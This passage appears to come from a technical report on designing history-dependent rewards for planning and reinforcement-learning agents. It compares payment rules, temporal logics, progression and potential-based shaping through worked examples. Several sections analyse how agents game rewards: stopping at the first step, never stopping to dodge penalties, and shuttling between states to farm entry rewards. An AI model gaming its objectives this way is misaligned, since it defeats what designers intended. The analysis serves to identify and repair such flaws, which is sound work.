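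Sometimes the state already shows whether something has been achieved. In the elevator problem, "served" stays true once a passenger has arrived. If the reward can depend on the states before and after a step, it can be given when a passenger changes from unserved to served, without extra memory. If it depends only on the state after the step, the planner must distinguish passengers who have just arrived from those who arrived earlier. The past-time methods that Thiébaux and colleagues tested created separate states for this purpose. Their method based on the dollar logic didn't, and it eventually became the fastest as the number of floors and passengers grew.

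### What the planning experiments measured

The other experiments in the 2006 paper measure computing time and the number of states, not how agents behave under the different rules. One of the test rewards is for the first time that n conditions are all true together. Tracking it multiplies the number of states by a constant, whatever n is, whereas tracking a reward for all n conditions having been true n steps ago multiplies it by a factor that grows like 2ⁿ. The comparison doesn't include a reward for every step at which the same n conditions hold, so it can't show how one-off and repeated rewards differ.

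In a small example from the same paper, a coin starts on tails. Flipping it gives heads half the time, while tilting it turns it over with probability 0.1. The agent receives a reward of 5 for the first head and 1 each time it completes the sequence heads, heads, tails. Its best policy is to flip on tails, tilt after a single head, which usually leaves the coin on heads, and flip after two heads in a row. If the agent instead received 5 at every step that shows heads, it should tilt whenever the coin shows heads, and it would complete the sequence only by accident.

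## Paying only when the run ends

An agent rewarded the first time it satisfies a formula keeps that reward even if it undoes its work at the next step. To prevent this, a designer can wait until the run is over and then evaluate each formula once, on the complete history. In their 2017 paper, Brafman and colleagues define the value of a run this way, applying the sum rule once, to the complete run, without discounting.

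### The stop action and the done marker

The rule needs a definite end, which many planning problems lack, so Brafman and colleagues add an action, stop, and a proposition, done, which starts out false. The only effect of stop is to make done true, and after that no action is available. Each formula f on the list becomes "done and f". Since "done and f" can be true at only one step of a run, the planner can keep the automata and algorithms it uses for per-step rewards.

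Suppose the list is (O coffee : 5) and (quiet : 1). A robot brings coffee at step 3 and chooses stop at step 6, when the house is quiet. It receives no reward at steps 0 to 6 and a reward of 6 at step 7, where done is true.

Taken literally, the recipe never gives a reward, because the automata in the 2017 paper read the state in which the agent acts, and the agent can't act once done is true. The automata have to read the state in which the agent arrives, as they do in the restraining-bolt paper. The stop action also adds a state to the history, a copy of the last one with done set to true. Formulas without Y keep their truth value, but if a robot arrives at p and stops at once, "p and not Y p" is no longer true, because p was already true one state earlier. Writing "done and Y f" avoids this because it evaluates f on the history before the stop action.

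In the restraining-bolt paper, De Giacomo and colleagues use a similar marker, Done, for episodic tasks such as games. Done becomes true when the world reaches a final configuration, where no action changes anything or earns further reward. The agent has no stop action, so it can end the run only by reaching such a configuration. A designer can include Done in only some formulas, so one list can combine end-of-run and per-step rewards.

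Planning research uses an action similar to stop. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) deals with soft goals, which add value to a plan if achieved but may be left unachieved. An "end" action closes the ordinary part of the plan. The planner must then, once for each goal, either "collect" it, which has zero cost but requires the goal to be true, or "forgo" it, which has a cost equal to the goal's value. Suppose two goals are worth 5 and 3, and a plan achieves only the first, at a cost of 2. The plan's net value is 5 − 2 = 3, and its cost in the converted problem is 2 + 3 = 5. These two numbers always add up to 8, so the plan with the lowest cost also has the highest net value. On 110 test problems, an ordinary cost-minimising planner found the best plan, or tied for it, in 97. The best of three planners built for soft goals did so in 34.

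### Judging the whole run

The strongest reason to give rewards only at the end of a run is that later events can spoil some behaviour. In the restraining-bolt paper's party example, a robot rewarded when it first achieves "exactly one drink" gets the reward after serving the first drink and keeps it even if it serves a second. With end-of-run rewards, serving the second drink loses the robot the reward.

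In the 2018 version of their paper, Brafman and colleagues describe a physician who should repeatedly check a patient and then update the record, uploading the records to a server occasionally "and always in the end". If rewards were given at every step, this physician would receive one at each upload that completes the pattern so far, even if the last patient's record never reached the server.

Each reward is also given at most once. A robot rewarded for "the door is closed" gets the same amount whether it closed the door once or a hundred times. Without discounting, (O p : r) is worth exactly r, whereas if rewards are given at every step, its value depends on the discount factor. The total can't exceed the sum of the positive rewards on the list, so a designer who writes 50 for one goal and 5 for another knows that the first is worth ten times as much.

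*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) adds a practical reason for waiting until the run ends. With self-driving cars and robots, it argues, judging a complete run "good" or "bad" is easier than rewarding each step. This is a good argument when people do the judging, but it matters less for a past-time formula, which has a truth value at every step.

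### No credit for the past

Brafman and colleagues point out that the agent must now try to make as many formulas true at once as it can, because it gets no "credit" for those it satisfied earlier. Suppose a robot rings two bells, one at a time, and a bell that has just rung needs one step to swing back. Let p be "the north bell is ringing", worth 3, and q "the south bell is ringing", worth 2. Under per-step payment, a robot that alternates between the bells for ten steps earns 5 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 25, and one that rings only the north bell earns 15. Under end-of-run payment, neither can earn more than 3. The best plan is to ring the north bell and stop, and any earlier ringing is wasted. (The swing-back is essential to the example. If the north bell could ring without a pause, per-step payment would favour ringing it all the time.)

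The remark about credit applies only to formulas that can become false again. With (O p : 3) and (O q : 2), the robot rings each bell once, in either order, and stops with a total reward of 5. So a designer can restore credit for past achievements by writing O in front of them. The sum of the rewards matters rather than the number of formulas, so one formula worth 10 is better than three worth 2 each.

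The 2017 paper states that the best behaviour under this rule "will differ" from the best behaviour under per-step payment, while the 2018 version has "may differ". The later wording is right, because if p is the only goal and stays true once achieved, reaching p as fast as possible is optimal under both rules, provided the agent then stops under this rule and continues under per-step payment.

Giving rewards only at the end of a run works poorly for upkeep tasks, such as keeping a house warm. With (warm : r), a robot can leave the house cold all day and still earn r by turning on the heating just before the end. A single cold step loses the whole reward if the formula is (H warm : r). If the owner values each warm hour equally, the list needs a separate formula for every possible number of warm hours, while rewarding every step takes only (warm : 1).

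### Stopping at the first step

The stop action creates a worse problem for formulas that are true from the start. In (H G : r), for example, G might be "the gate is shut". If G is true in the first state, so is H G, and the agent can choose stop immediately and collect r, even though the designer wanted it to guard the gate all night.

Suppose the agent can at best keep the chance of losing G down to ε per step. If it plans to choose stop at step n, the reward arrives at step n + 1, provided G has survived n steps:

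value of stopping at step n = r × βⁿ⁺¹ × (1 − ε)ⁿ

Each extra step multiplies the value by β(1 − ε). If there is any risk (ε above 0) or discounting (β below 1), this factor is below 1 and stopping at step 0 is strictly best. With a 1% risk per step and no discounting, staying for 20 steps reduces the expected reward by about 18%, as does β = 0.99 with no risk. All stopping times tie only if β = 1 and the agent can keep G true with certainty. If the reward is given at every step instead, the same formula gives the agent a reason to keep G true for as long as possible.

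Other rewards on the list may not be enough to keep the agent working. Suppose the list contains (H nothing broken : 100) and (O coffee : 5), and fetching the coffee carries a 10% risk of breaking a vase. A robot that fetches the coffee expects a reward of 0.9 × 100 + 5 = 95, while one that stops at once gets 100.

An agent can also misuse the stop action by never choosing it. If it has broken something and the list would now give it a negative total, it can keep the run going forever and receive 0.

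In *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020) look for the policy most likely to satisfy a formula. They count a run as a success if at least one initial part of it satisfies the formula, so that a system can declare its work complete once it has met its goals. This suits a robot that has to assemble an object. But for "always G", every run that begins with G true counts as a success, even if G fails at the second state.

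### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to stop the agent from choosing when the run ends. Camacho and colleagues require an end action at a fixed final step. In one of their tests, an agent fights fires on a grid of nine cells. At the end of a run of length 10, it earns 100 for each cell that has never burned for more than two turns in a row. An agent that did nothing averaged 263 out of a possible 900. If it had been free to choose when to stop, it could have earned all 900 by stopping in the first state, because no cell can have burned for three turns by then.

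Fixing when the run ends also creates problems. The best action then depends on how many steps are left, so the planner needs a separate policy for each step. An agent that finishes early has to wait, and while waiting it may lose what it achieved. Events near the end can also be left out of the reward. In the fire problem, the agent gets no penalty for a cell that catches fire in the last two turns.

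A designer who wants to keep the stop action can require a minimum run length instead. The formula "H G and Y Y Y true" is false until three steps have passed, and k copies of Y set the minimum at k steps. The tracker must count up to k. The agent will still leave at the first permitted moment, so k has to equal the length of watch the designer wants, and no single k works if that length varies from night to night.

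If the reward requires an achievement, the robot can't earn it by ending the run before the work is done. For the robot with the vase, the list could be (H nothing broken and O coffee : 100) and (O coffee : 5). Stopping at once now earns 0, a careful delivery 105 and a clumsy one 5, so the robot fetches the coffee. This seems the best repair when there is a job to finish, but it weakens the protection of the vase. If the coffee machine is out of order, even a careful robot can't earn the 100, so the list gives it no reason to avoid breaking things. The repair also doesn't suit a guard, whose whole job is to make sure nothing happens, because there is no achievement to require.

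Keeping track of required achievements also takes memory. Wells and colleagues tested formulas that require a robot to visit n places in any order and avoid certain others throughout. The smallest automaton had 258 states for eight places, 514 for nine and 1,026 for ten, because its states have to record which places the robot has visited.

### The reward as a surprise

In the 2017 paper, Brafman and colleagues raise the objection that their own proposal makes the reward a "surprise" when the agent finally chooses stop. They suggest monitors that give earlier signals. The objection applies to agents that learn by trial and error and to planners that look only a few steps ahead. A planner that can compute far enough ahead isn't surprised, because the tracker state shows at every step what reward stop would give.

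The stop action makes learning even harder. Suppose a learner begins by choosing at random among four moves and the stop action. The chance that a run lasts beyond 20 choices is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Most of its early runs will therefore be short, and hardly any will be long enough to complete a long task.

Camacho and colleagues measured the effect of late rewards on planners. In a simulated degree programme, the only reward came for passing every course in a permitted order. With nine courses, two of five planner configurations earned it in all 30 runs. With twelve courses, the five together earned it in only two of 150 runs, and with sixteen they never did. In the fire problem, four of the five ran out of memory, which Camacho and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of rewards. These planners had a full model of the problem, which a learner lacks.

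Theoretical results on learning from one signal per run are mixed. Chatterji and colleagues prove that it can work even if the learner doesn't know the rule behind the good and bad labels, as long as the rule belongs to a known family. In their setting, the average reward lost per run, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) proves that with yes-or-no feedback, the total loss can nevertheless include an exponential factor that no algorithm can avoid. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) cites an even worse result for learners that see only the total reward and not the states they passed through. Their loss, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the length of the run. An agent with stop and done is better off than those learners because it can see both its states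 and the tracker.

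## Paying before the behaviour is complete

A carelessly written formula about the future can trigger a reward for something that hasn't happened and may never happen, but a past-time formula can't trigger one too early. Some designers deliberately give rewards early, because a learner that gets nothing until the end of a long task may never discover how to complete it.

### The dollar logic

Thiébaux and colleagues write rewards in a logic whose formulas are read forward from the first state of a run. "Next f" means that f holds at the next step, and "always f" means that f holds from now on. "f until g" means that f holds from now until g does, or forever if g never does. The symbol $ means "the reward is received now", so "always (p implies $)" means that the agent receives the reward whenever p is true.

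Nothing in the world makes $ true or false. Its truth depends on which histories earn the reward, and the formula is supposed to settle that. Let B be any set of histories, and count $ as true at a step if the history up to that step is in B. Thiébaux and colleagues consider every B that makes the formula hold in all possible runs, and reward only the histories that all these sets have in common:

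rewarded histories of f = intersection of all sets B such that f holds in every run when $ marks the histories in B

For "always (p implies $)", B must contain every history that ends in p. It may contain others, since the formula allows extra rewards. The intersection of all such sets B removes these extras and leaves exactly the histories that end in p. Thiébaux and colleagues call this semantics "stingy" because a history is rewarded only if the formula can't hold otherwise.

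The logic deliberately has no way to write "not $" or "p will happen eventually". A formula that requires p to happen is false in any run without p, whatever B contains, so no B qualifies. By convention, the intersection of no sets contains everything, so every history would earn the reward. "Until" has to be weak for the same reason. "Not p until (p and $)" holds in a run where p never happens, whereas with the more common strong "until" it would be false in that run and would reward every history.

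The position of $ determines how often the agent receives the reward. "Always (p implies always $)" gives it at the first p and at every later step, like (O p : r), while "not p until (p and $)" gives it only at the first p.

### Progression

The definition refers to every possible run, so a planner can't apply it directly. Thiébaux and colleagues instead use a technique called progression, which rewrites the formula after each state so that it describes what must hold from the next step on. At each step, the planner does the following:

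1. It sets $ to false and rewrites the formula. Conditions such as p become true or false according to the current state, and "next f" becomes f. "f until g" becomes "g now, or else f now and (f until g) from the next step".
2. If the result isn't false, the formula can still hold without a reward at this step. The planner gives none and carries the result forward.
3. If the result is false, the planner gives the reward, rewrites the same formula again with $ set to true, and carries that result forward.

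In a state without p, "not p" is true and "p and $" is false. If $ is also false, the formula "not p until (p and $)" becomes "false or (true and (not p until (p and $)))", which simplifies to the original formula. The agent receives no reward, and the planner carries the formula forward unchanged.

Now suppose p is true in the next state. With $ false, "p and $" is still false, and "not p" is now false too, so the whole formula becomes false. The planner therefore gives the reward and tries again with $ true. This makes "p and $" true, and with it the whole formula. From then on the planner carries forward just "true", which can never become false, so it gives no more rewards.

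"Always (p implies always $)" also stays unchanged until the first p. At that step the planner gives the reward, and the formula it carries forward simplifies to "always $". Setting $ to false makes this formula false at every later step, so the agent receives the reward every time.

The formula carried forward is the tracker state. In the two-state process, "not p until (p and $)" corresponds to the bit at "no", and "true" corresponds to the bit at "yes". The planner creates each tracker state only when its search reaches it, which suits planners that explore a small part of a large problem.

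### Formulas that reward the wrong histories

The formula "next p implies $" makes a reward due now if p will hold at the next step. It is equivalent to "next not p, or $". Suppose p is false at step 0 and true at step 1. At step 0, with $ false, the formula becomes "not p". This isn't false, so the planner gives no reward and carries the formula forward. At step 1, "not p" becomes false, and setting $ to true doesn't help because "not p" doesn't contain $. It is then too late to give the reward that was due at step 0.

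The planner then raises an exception and shows the user the sequence of states that caused it. If p had been false at step 1, the formula would have become true and the user would have seen no warning. Under the definition, however, the agent should receive a reward at the start of every run, whether or not p follows. This is because p might follow any first state, so every B that works must contain every history of length one. Gretton calls the progression algorithm "simply wrong" for this formula.

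"Always (p implies $) or always (not p implies $)" fails differently, because it doesn't determine which histories to reward. Rewarding every history that ends in p makes it hold, and so does rewarding every history that ends in "not p". The intersection of these two sets is empty, so no history earns the reward, although the formula can't hold in every run without rewards. The planner makes an arbitrary choice instead. If the first state has p, the planner avoids a reward there by dropping the "p implies $" half, then rewards every later step without p. If the first state lacks p, it rewards every later step with p. The formula never becomes false, so the planner doesn't raise an exception.

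Thiébaux and colleagues exclude both kinds of failure by allowing only reward-normal formulas. For such a formula, whether a history must earn the reward doesn't depend on what comes later, and there is a single smallest set of rewarded histories. More exactly, the formula holds in a run if and only if the agent receives a reward at every step where the definition requires one, and extra rewards don't affect whether it holds. They call the intuition "no funny business". They prove that progression gives the right rewards for these formulas as long as the formula never becomes false.

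That last condition matters even for reward-normal formulas. "Next next true implies $" is reward-normal, and it is equivalent to $ because a run always has a further step. But the planner does not detect in time that a reward is due at step 0, and later raises an exception. It could recover by going back and changing its decision, but Thiébaux and colleagues rule this out to save computing time. An algorithm can test whether a formula is reward-normal, but in the worst case this is as hard as deciding whether a formula of the logic is valid. Thiébaux and colleagues advise avoiding rewards that depend explicitly on the future.

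Gretton's example "$ or next $" means that the agent should receive a reward now or at the next step, with no condition on the world. With $ false, the formula becomes "$", so the planner gives nothing at step 0 and has to give the reward at step 1, the last permitted moment. Gretton calls this result "arguably" incorrect, because under the definition no history earns the reward.

To prevent such cases, Gretton restricts how designers may build formulas. Let M be a condition on the current state, without $ or temporal operators. A permitted formula F has one of these forms:

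F = $, or next F, or (M or F), or (F until M), or (F and F)

One side of every "or" is thus a plain fact about the present, so a formula can't contain a choice between two rewards. The grammar excludes "next p implies $" because "next not p" isn't a plain fact about the present. Taken literally, it also excludes "not p until (p and $)" because the $ is on the wrong side of "until". A designer can write the same behaviour as "(p implies $) and (next (p implies $) until p)". At each step until p happens, this formula requires a reward at the next step if p happens then. It requires nothing afterwards.

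### Early rewards on purpose

To guide planners through long tasks, Camacho, Chen and colleagues, in *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards*, add smaller rewards for progress on the way. Researchers call this reward shaping. They translate each formula into an automaton and give each automaton state a number, its potential, written Φ. The potential is higher the closer the state is to satisfying the formula. At each step the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

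shaping reward = β × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

For the robot that should give a patient medication after lunch, Camacho and colleagues suggest a potential of 0 before lunch, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medication. With β = 0.9, the robot receives 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45 for lunch and 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 40 for the medication. It loses 5 for each step it waits between the two, since 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5.

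The effect on planners was large. They had hardly ever completed the simulated degree programme when it had twelve or more courses. With a potential that rose with each course passed and fell to zero if the agent broke the rules on course order, four of the five planner configurations succeeded in all 30 runs at every problem size. The fifth, a basic planner that looked only three steps ahead, succeeded in 29 or 30. The firefighting problem used a crude potential, equal to the full reward value in accepting states and zero elsewhere. With it, the four configurations that had run out of memory averaged between 617 and 637 out of 900, and the basic planner improved from 423 to 527.

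### Why the agent can't farm a potential

An agent rewarded for progress might make progress, undo it and make it again. This has happened with rewards for moving towards a goal. Basing the rewards on potentials prevents this. In the two-state process, let the potential Φ be 1 in s1 and 0 in s0.

| Move | Shaping reward | With β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| stay in s0 | 0 | 0 |
| s0 to s1 | β | 0.9 |
| stay in s1 | β − 1 | −0.1 |
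| s1 to s0 | −1 | −1 |

An agent that enters s1 and leaves at the next step receives 0.9 and then −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 and the total is zero. An agent that enters s1 and stays forever receives 0.9 and then −0.1 at every later step. Discounted, these losses add up to −0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.9, so the total is again zero.

The factor β is essential. Without it, the shaping reward would be the new potential minus the old one, so entering s1 would add 1 and leaving would subtract 0.9 after discounting. The agent would then gain 0.1 from each round trip, and an agent that stayed in s1 would keep the whole 1.

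The same cancellation works for any potential. Over n steps, each state's potential enters the total once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign of the same discounted size, on departure. Only the first and last states are left over:

discounted total of n shaping rewards = βⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, βⁿ shrinks to zero, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence.

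Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. If the added reward has the form β Φ(new state) − Φ(old state), the same policies are optimal with and without it. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the proof in terms of the value of taking an action in a state. Shaping lowers this value by Φ of that state, whichever action the agent takes, so the best action stays the best. It lowers every policy's value in the same way, so a policy that falls short of the optimum by 1 without shaping still falls short by 1 with it.

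The theorem requires the shaping reward to use the same β as the agent's total, and Φ to depend only on the state. It also assumes a finite number of states, which keeps Φ bounded. Without discounting (β = 1), every policy must eventually reach a final state that the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more, and Φ must be zero there. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other form of added reward can make the agent's behaviour worse in some decision process, so no other form is safe for a designer who knows nothing about the process.

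A potential over automaton states depends on the history, but it can still meet the condition that Φ depend only on the state. The automaton state is part of the tracker, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Φ becomes a fixed function once the state includes it. The experiments of Ng and colleagues already included such a potential. An agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then a goal, and its state recorded how many flags it had collected. The potential was minus the estimated number of steps still needed. For example, if the direct trip to the goal takes about 20 steps and the agent has completed three of its five subgoals, the estimate is (5 − 3 − 0.5)/5 × 20 = 6 steps and the potential is −6.

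If the estimate Φ(s) equals the best total reward obtainable from s, the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

### Runs that end and potentials that change

In a run that stops after n steps, the term βⁿ Φ(sₙ) remains. If the medication robot's run ends after ten steps with lunch eaten and no medication taken, the robot keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 50, or about 17, for a task it didn't complete. Camacho and colleagues therefore subtract the leftover potential with the final action. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the equivalent rule that the potential of every terminal state must be zero. A designer who gives the accepting state the highest potential and ends the run there breaks this rule unless the program subtracts that potential.

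A potential may also change during a run. Camacho and colleagues suggest shrinking it as the time limit approaches, to encourage early success. Both papers cite a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the theorem still holds for changing potentials. The credits and deductions then cancel only if the program deducts the same amount when the agent leaves a state as it credited when the agent arrived. A program that recalculates the old state's potential with its newest estimate loses this cancellation.

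Sometimes the agent can't be sure which automaton state it is in, because its sensors are unreliable. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines the potential of a belief as the expected potential over the automaton states the agent considers possible. Suppose the medication robot believes there is a 10% chance that the patient has had lunch, then sees an empty plate and raises this to 80%. The potential rises from 5 to 40, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × 40 − 5 = 31. If the plate turns out to belong to somebody else, the potential falls again and the robot loses what it gained. The rewards still cancel over a run, so the robot can't gain by repeatedly changing its belief.

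A bonus that the agent can collect only once is not a substitute for a potential. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which deals with rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate but can still change which course of events the agent prefers. If the robot received a plain bonus of 50 for lunch, it would give up as much as 50 in other rewards to serve lunch, even when there was no medication in the house. With the potential, it would receive 45 for lunch and lose 5 at every step afterwards, which comes to zero in the long run.

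### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that potentials don't change the best policy, but they can make it harder for a learner to find. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping learning agents safe, tested potentials based on the shortest path through an automaton. With one learning algorithm, training became slightly unstable and ended with a suboptimal policy. With another, the agent fell back on the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. An alternative scheme based on cycles improved the results with both algorithms.

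Potentials over automaton states also give no guidance while the automaton stays in the same state. After lunch, the medication robot loses 5 per step whether it walks towards the medicine cabinet or away from it. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) criticise automatic shaping for this reason in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. A designer can add the distance to the cabinet to the potential without losing the guarantee, but has to work out that distance for each environment.

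### Rewards for partial satisfaction

Adalat and Belardinelli prefer to reward partial satisfaction directly. They use a reward monitor, a machine that reads the run one state at a time and outputs a reward at each step. In their Boolean monitors, a formula is either satisfied or not, as in the per-step rule. In their quantitative monitors, each condition has a degree between 0 and 1. The degree of "not f" is 1 minus the degree of f, and the degree of "f and g" is the lower of the degrees of f and g. For "eventually f", the monitor stores the highest degree of f so far, and for "always f", it stores the lowest. At each step, it outputs the current degree of the whole formula multiplied by a weight.

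One of the test problems is a cart that must balance a pole. The condition "balanced" has degree 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. The formula "always balanced" has a weight of 4. Once the pole has tilted to half the limit, the agent receives at most 2 per step for this formula, however steady the pole is later.

These rewards don't have the form that the theorem requires, because the agent receives the current degree again at every step rather than a discounted difference. The agent can therefore keep collecting reward for partial success. Suppose a robot has reached degree 0.5 of "eventually at the goal" and can either stay where it is or make one attempt to reach the goal. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. Otherwise, the robot breaks a safety rule and the monitor outputs 0 for the rest of the run. With β = 0.9 and a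 weight of 1, staying is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 from the next step on, and the attempt is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the robot stays. Under a Boolean monitor, staying is worth nothing, so the robot should make the attempt.

The designer may prefer the cautious robot. In that case, the degrees are part of the goal as well as a learning aid, and the designer has to choose them as carefully as the weights. A designer who wants only the learning aid could use the degree as a potential and add β × (new degree) − (old degree) to the Boolean reward.

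Either way, the learner needs to know the stored highest and lowest degrees. Taken literally, Adalat and Belardinelli's definition gives the learner the state of the world and the monitor's position but not these degrees. Two situations that look the same to the learner can then earn different rewards, as happens when a learner lacks the tracker bit for a first achievement.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared quantitative and Boolean monitors on twelve tasks. They measured how much of each task agents completed, averaged over training, with a score that the agents couldn't see. Quantitative monitors scored higher on eleven tasks, with the largest gain on swinging up a two-part pendulum, from 5% to 95%. On the twelfth, crossing a frozen lake, the Boolean monitor scored 62% and the quantitative one 59%, so the paper's claim that quantitative monitors always match or beat Boolean ones is slightly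 too strong. The handwritten reward functions that came with the tasks did better than the quantitative monitors on nine of the twelve.

### Rewards for increases in satisfaction

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) also gives formulas degrees, but these depend on time. "Eventually p" has value βⁿ if p first holds at step n, so earlier is better. "Always p" has value 1 − βⁿ if p first fails at step n, so a later failure is better. The paper constructs an automaton whose discounted rewards add up to exactly the formula's value. For "eventually" and "until", the reward at step n is the increase in the formula's value at that step, divided by βⁿ to offset the discounting.

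For "eventually p", the agent receives 1 − β at the first p and at every step from then on, which is the per-step rule for (O p : 1 − β). The rewards from the first p onward are worth exactly 1 at that moment, whatever β is, and this removes one objection to the rule. For "always p", the agent receives 1 − β at each step until p first fails, as with (H p : 1 − β).

The method works well for "eventually always p", which rewards long stretches of p that start early. The formula's value is the value of the best stretch so far. In the table, β = 0.9 and p is true at every step except 2 and 3.

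| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | – | – | true | true | true | true | true |
| value so far | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| reward | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

When p returns at step 4, the agent gets no reward until step 7, when the new stretch becomes worth more than the old one. An agent that keeps switching p off and on gets no reward for stretches that aren't worth more than its best one so far.

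These rewards look like potential-based ones. If Φ at step n is the value so far divided by βⁿ, the reward is β × (new Φ) − (old Φ). However, this Φ grows without limit as βⁿ shrinks, which violates the requirement that potentials stay bounded, and the leftover term βⁿ Φ equals the value of the formula instead of vanishing. Alur and colleagues intend this, because these rewards are the agent's whole reward and have to distinguish good runs from bad ones. They guarantee that an agent with the highest expected total reward also achieves the highest expected value of the formula, provided that all operators in the formula use the same discount factor as the agent.

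The optimal policy for such a value can still surprise a designer. Alur and colleagues consider "always p and eventually not p", where the agent can stay in a state with p or leave it for good. No run satisfies this formula in ordinary logic, so an agent rewarded only for satisfying it would have no reason to prefer one plan to another. When satisfaction is measured in degrees, an agent that leaves after k steps receives the lower of 1 − βᵏ and βᵏ. For β = 0.99, the best policy is to stay for 69 steps and then leave, which earns about half of the maximum reward.

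## When the payment rule changes the best policy

If β = 0.9 and the run never ends, an agent that receives r at every step from the first p onwards collects ten times as much as one that receives it once. Even so, the same policy is often best for both agents, and when it isn't, the cause can be identified. The figures below are calculated for this report from the definitions of the rules, except where credited to a paper.

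### One persistent formula

Let T be the first step at which p holds. Under first-achievement payment, the agent receives r at step T, which is worth r × βᵀ at the start of the run. With (O p : r) under per-step payment, it receives r at step T and at every later step:

r βᵀ + r βᵀ⁺¹ + r βᵀ⁺² + … = r βᵀ / (1 − β)

If p never happens, both totals are zero. So in every possible run, the per-step total is the first-achievement total multiplied by 1/(1 − β), a number the agent can't influence. Averaging over runs doesn't change this factor, so a policy that is best under one rule is best under the other. This result requires an endless run, a fixed β and no other rewards.

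The last requirement is stricter than necessary. If every formula on the list is persistent, moving all of them from one rule to the other multiplies every total reward by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. Fining the agent for being late also leaves the best policy unchanged. With (H not p : −r), the agent loses r at each step before the first p, for a total reward of −r(1 − βᵀ)/(1 − β). This is the total for (O p : r) minus the constant r/(1 − β), so the best policy again maximizes the expected value of βᵀ.

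That expected value appears in the literature under several names. The automata of Alur and colleagues, described earlier, produce it by giving the agent 1 − β at every step from the first p onwards. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) derives it from a logic whose operators can expire. At each step, "eventually p" expires with a small fixed probability μ. The formula succeeds if p comes first, which has probability (1 − μ)ᵀ for a given T, so μ corresponds to 1 − β. *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani, 2021) describes a representation that stores the expected discount at the first visit for every pair of places, so that an agent can look up how soon a policy will take it from one to the other.

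Their table also reduces the computation needed to evaluate a policy when every place has a reward that the agent can collect only once. Tracking which rewards have been collected would take one bit per place, so 20 places would mean about a million copies of each state. The table avoids these copies, but it covers only policies that choose actions by location alone. A policy that skips places the agent has already emptied still needs the bits.

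### The two-state process with β = 0.9

In the two-state process, p holds in s1. Action a takes the agent from s0 to s1 with probability 0.1, and action b does so with probability 0.5. Here r = 1.

Let x be the expected value of βᵀ for an agent in s0 that always picks b. After one step, which costs a factor of 0.9, it is either in s1, where p holds at once and the discount is 1, or back where it started:

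x = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x)

This gives 0.55x = 0.45, so x = 0.818. For action a, the equation is x = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9x), so x = 0.474. These are the values of the two actions under first-achievement payment, so the agent should use b. With (O p : 1), both values are ten times as large, 8.18 and 4.74, so the agent should still use b. Once p has happened, the agent has no reason under either rule to prefer staying to leaving.

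With (p : 1) under per-step payment, the agent has to be in s1 to earn anything. If it stays there, it collects 1 at every step, which is worth 10 on arrival and 0.818 × 10 = 8.18 from s0, the same as for O p. Now suppose it goes back to s0 after every arrival. Write V₀ for the value of this plan in s0 and V₁ for its value on arrival in s1:

V₁ = 1 + 0.9 × V₀

V₀ = 0.818 × V₁

Solving the two equations gives V₁ = 3.79 and V₀ = 3.10. Shuttling is therefore much worse than staying, as it should be when the agent's task is to keep p true.

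Under entry payment, shuttling is also worth 3.10, because each visit to s1 lasts one step and earns 1. But staying in s1 now earns only one reward, worth 0.818 from s0. The best policy is therefore to shuttle, leaving s1 immediately and returning as fast as possible.

| Rule, with r = 1 | Use b, then stay in s1 | Use b, always return to s0 |
|---|---|---|
| first-achievement payment for p | 0.818 | 0.818 |
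| per-step payment for O p | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| per-step payment for p | 8.18 | 3.10 |
| entry payment for p | 0.818 | 3.10 |
| end-of-run payment for O p, with a stop action | 0.736 if it stops on arrival | 0.736 if it stops on arrival |

(The last row assumes that stopping takes a step, as in the scheme by Brafman and colleagues, hence 0.9 × 0.818.)

Under entry payment, the loop brings enough reward to make up for using a poor action. An agent that uses action a, which fails nine times in ten, and then shuttles gets 0.826, slightly more than the 0.818 for an agent that uses action b and stays put.

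A designer might try to break the loop by giving the agent a penalty c each time it leaves s1. One more round trip is worth 0.9 × 0.818 = 0.736 to the agent when it leaves, so it keeps looping if c is below 0.736. With β = 0.99, the penalty has to be at least 0.97 to stop the loop. An agent that cares enough about the future will stop looping only if the penalty for leaving is nearly as large as the reward for arriving. Potential-based shaping removes the gain in the same way, by taking back on departure the reward given on arrival.

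### Where loops come from

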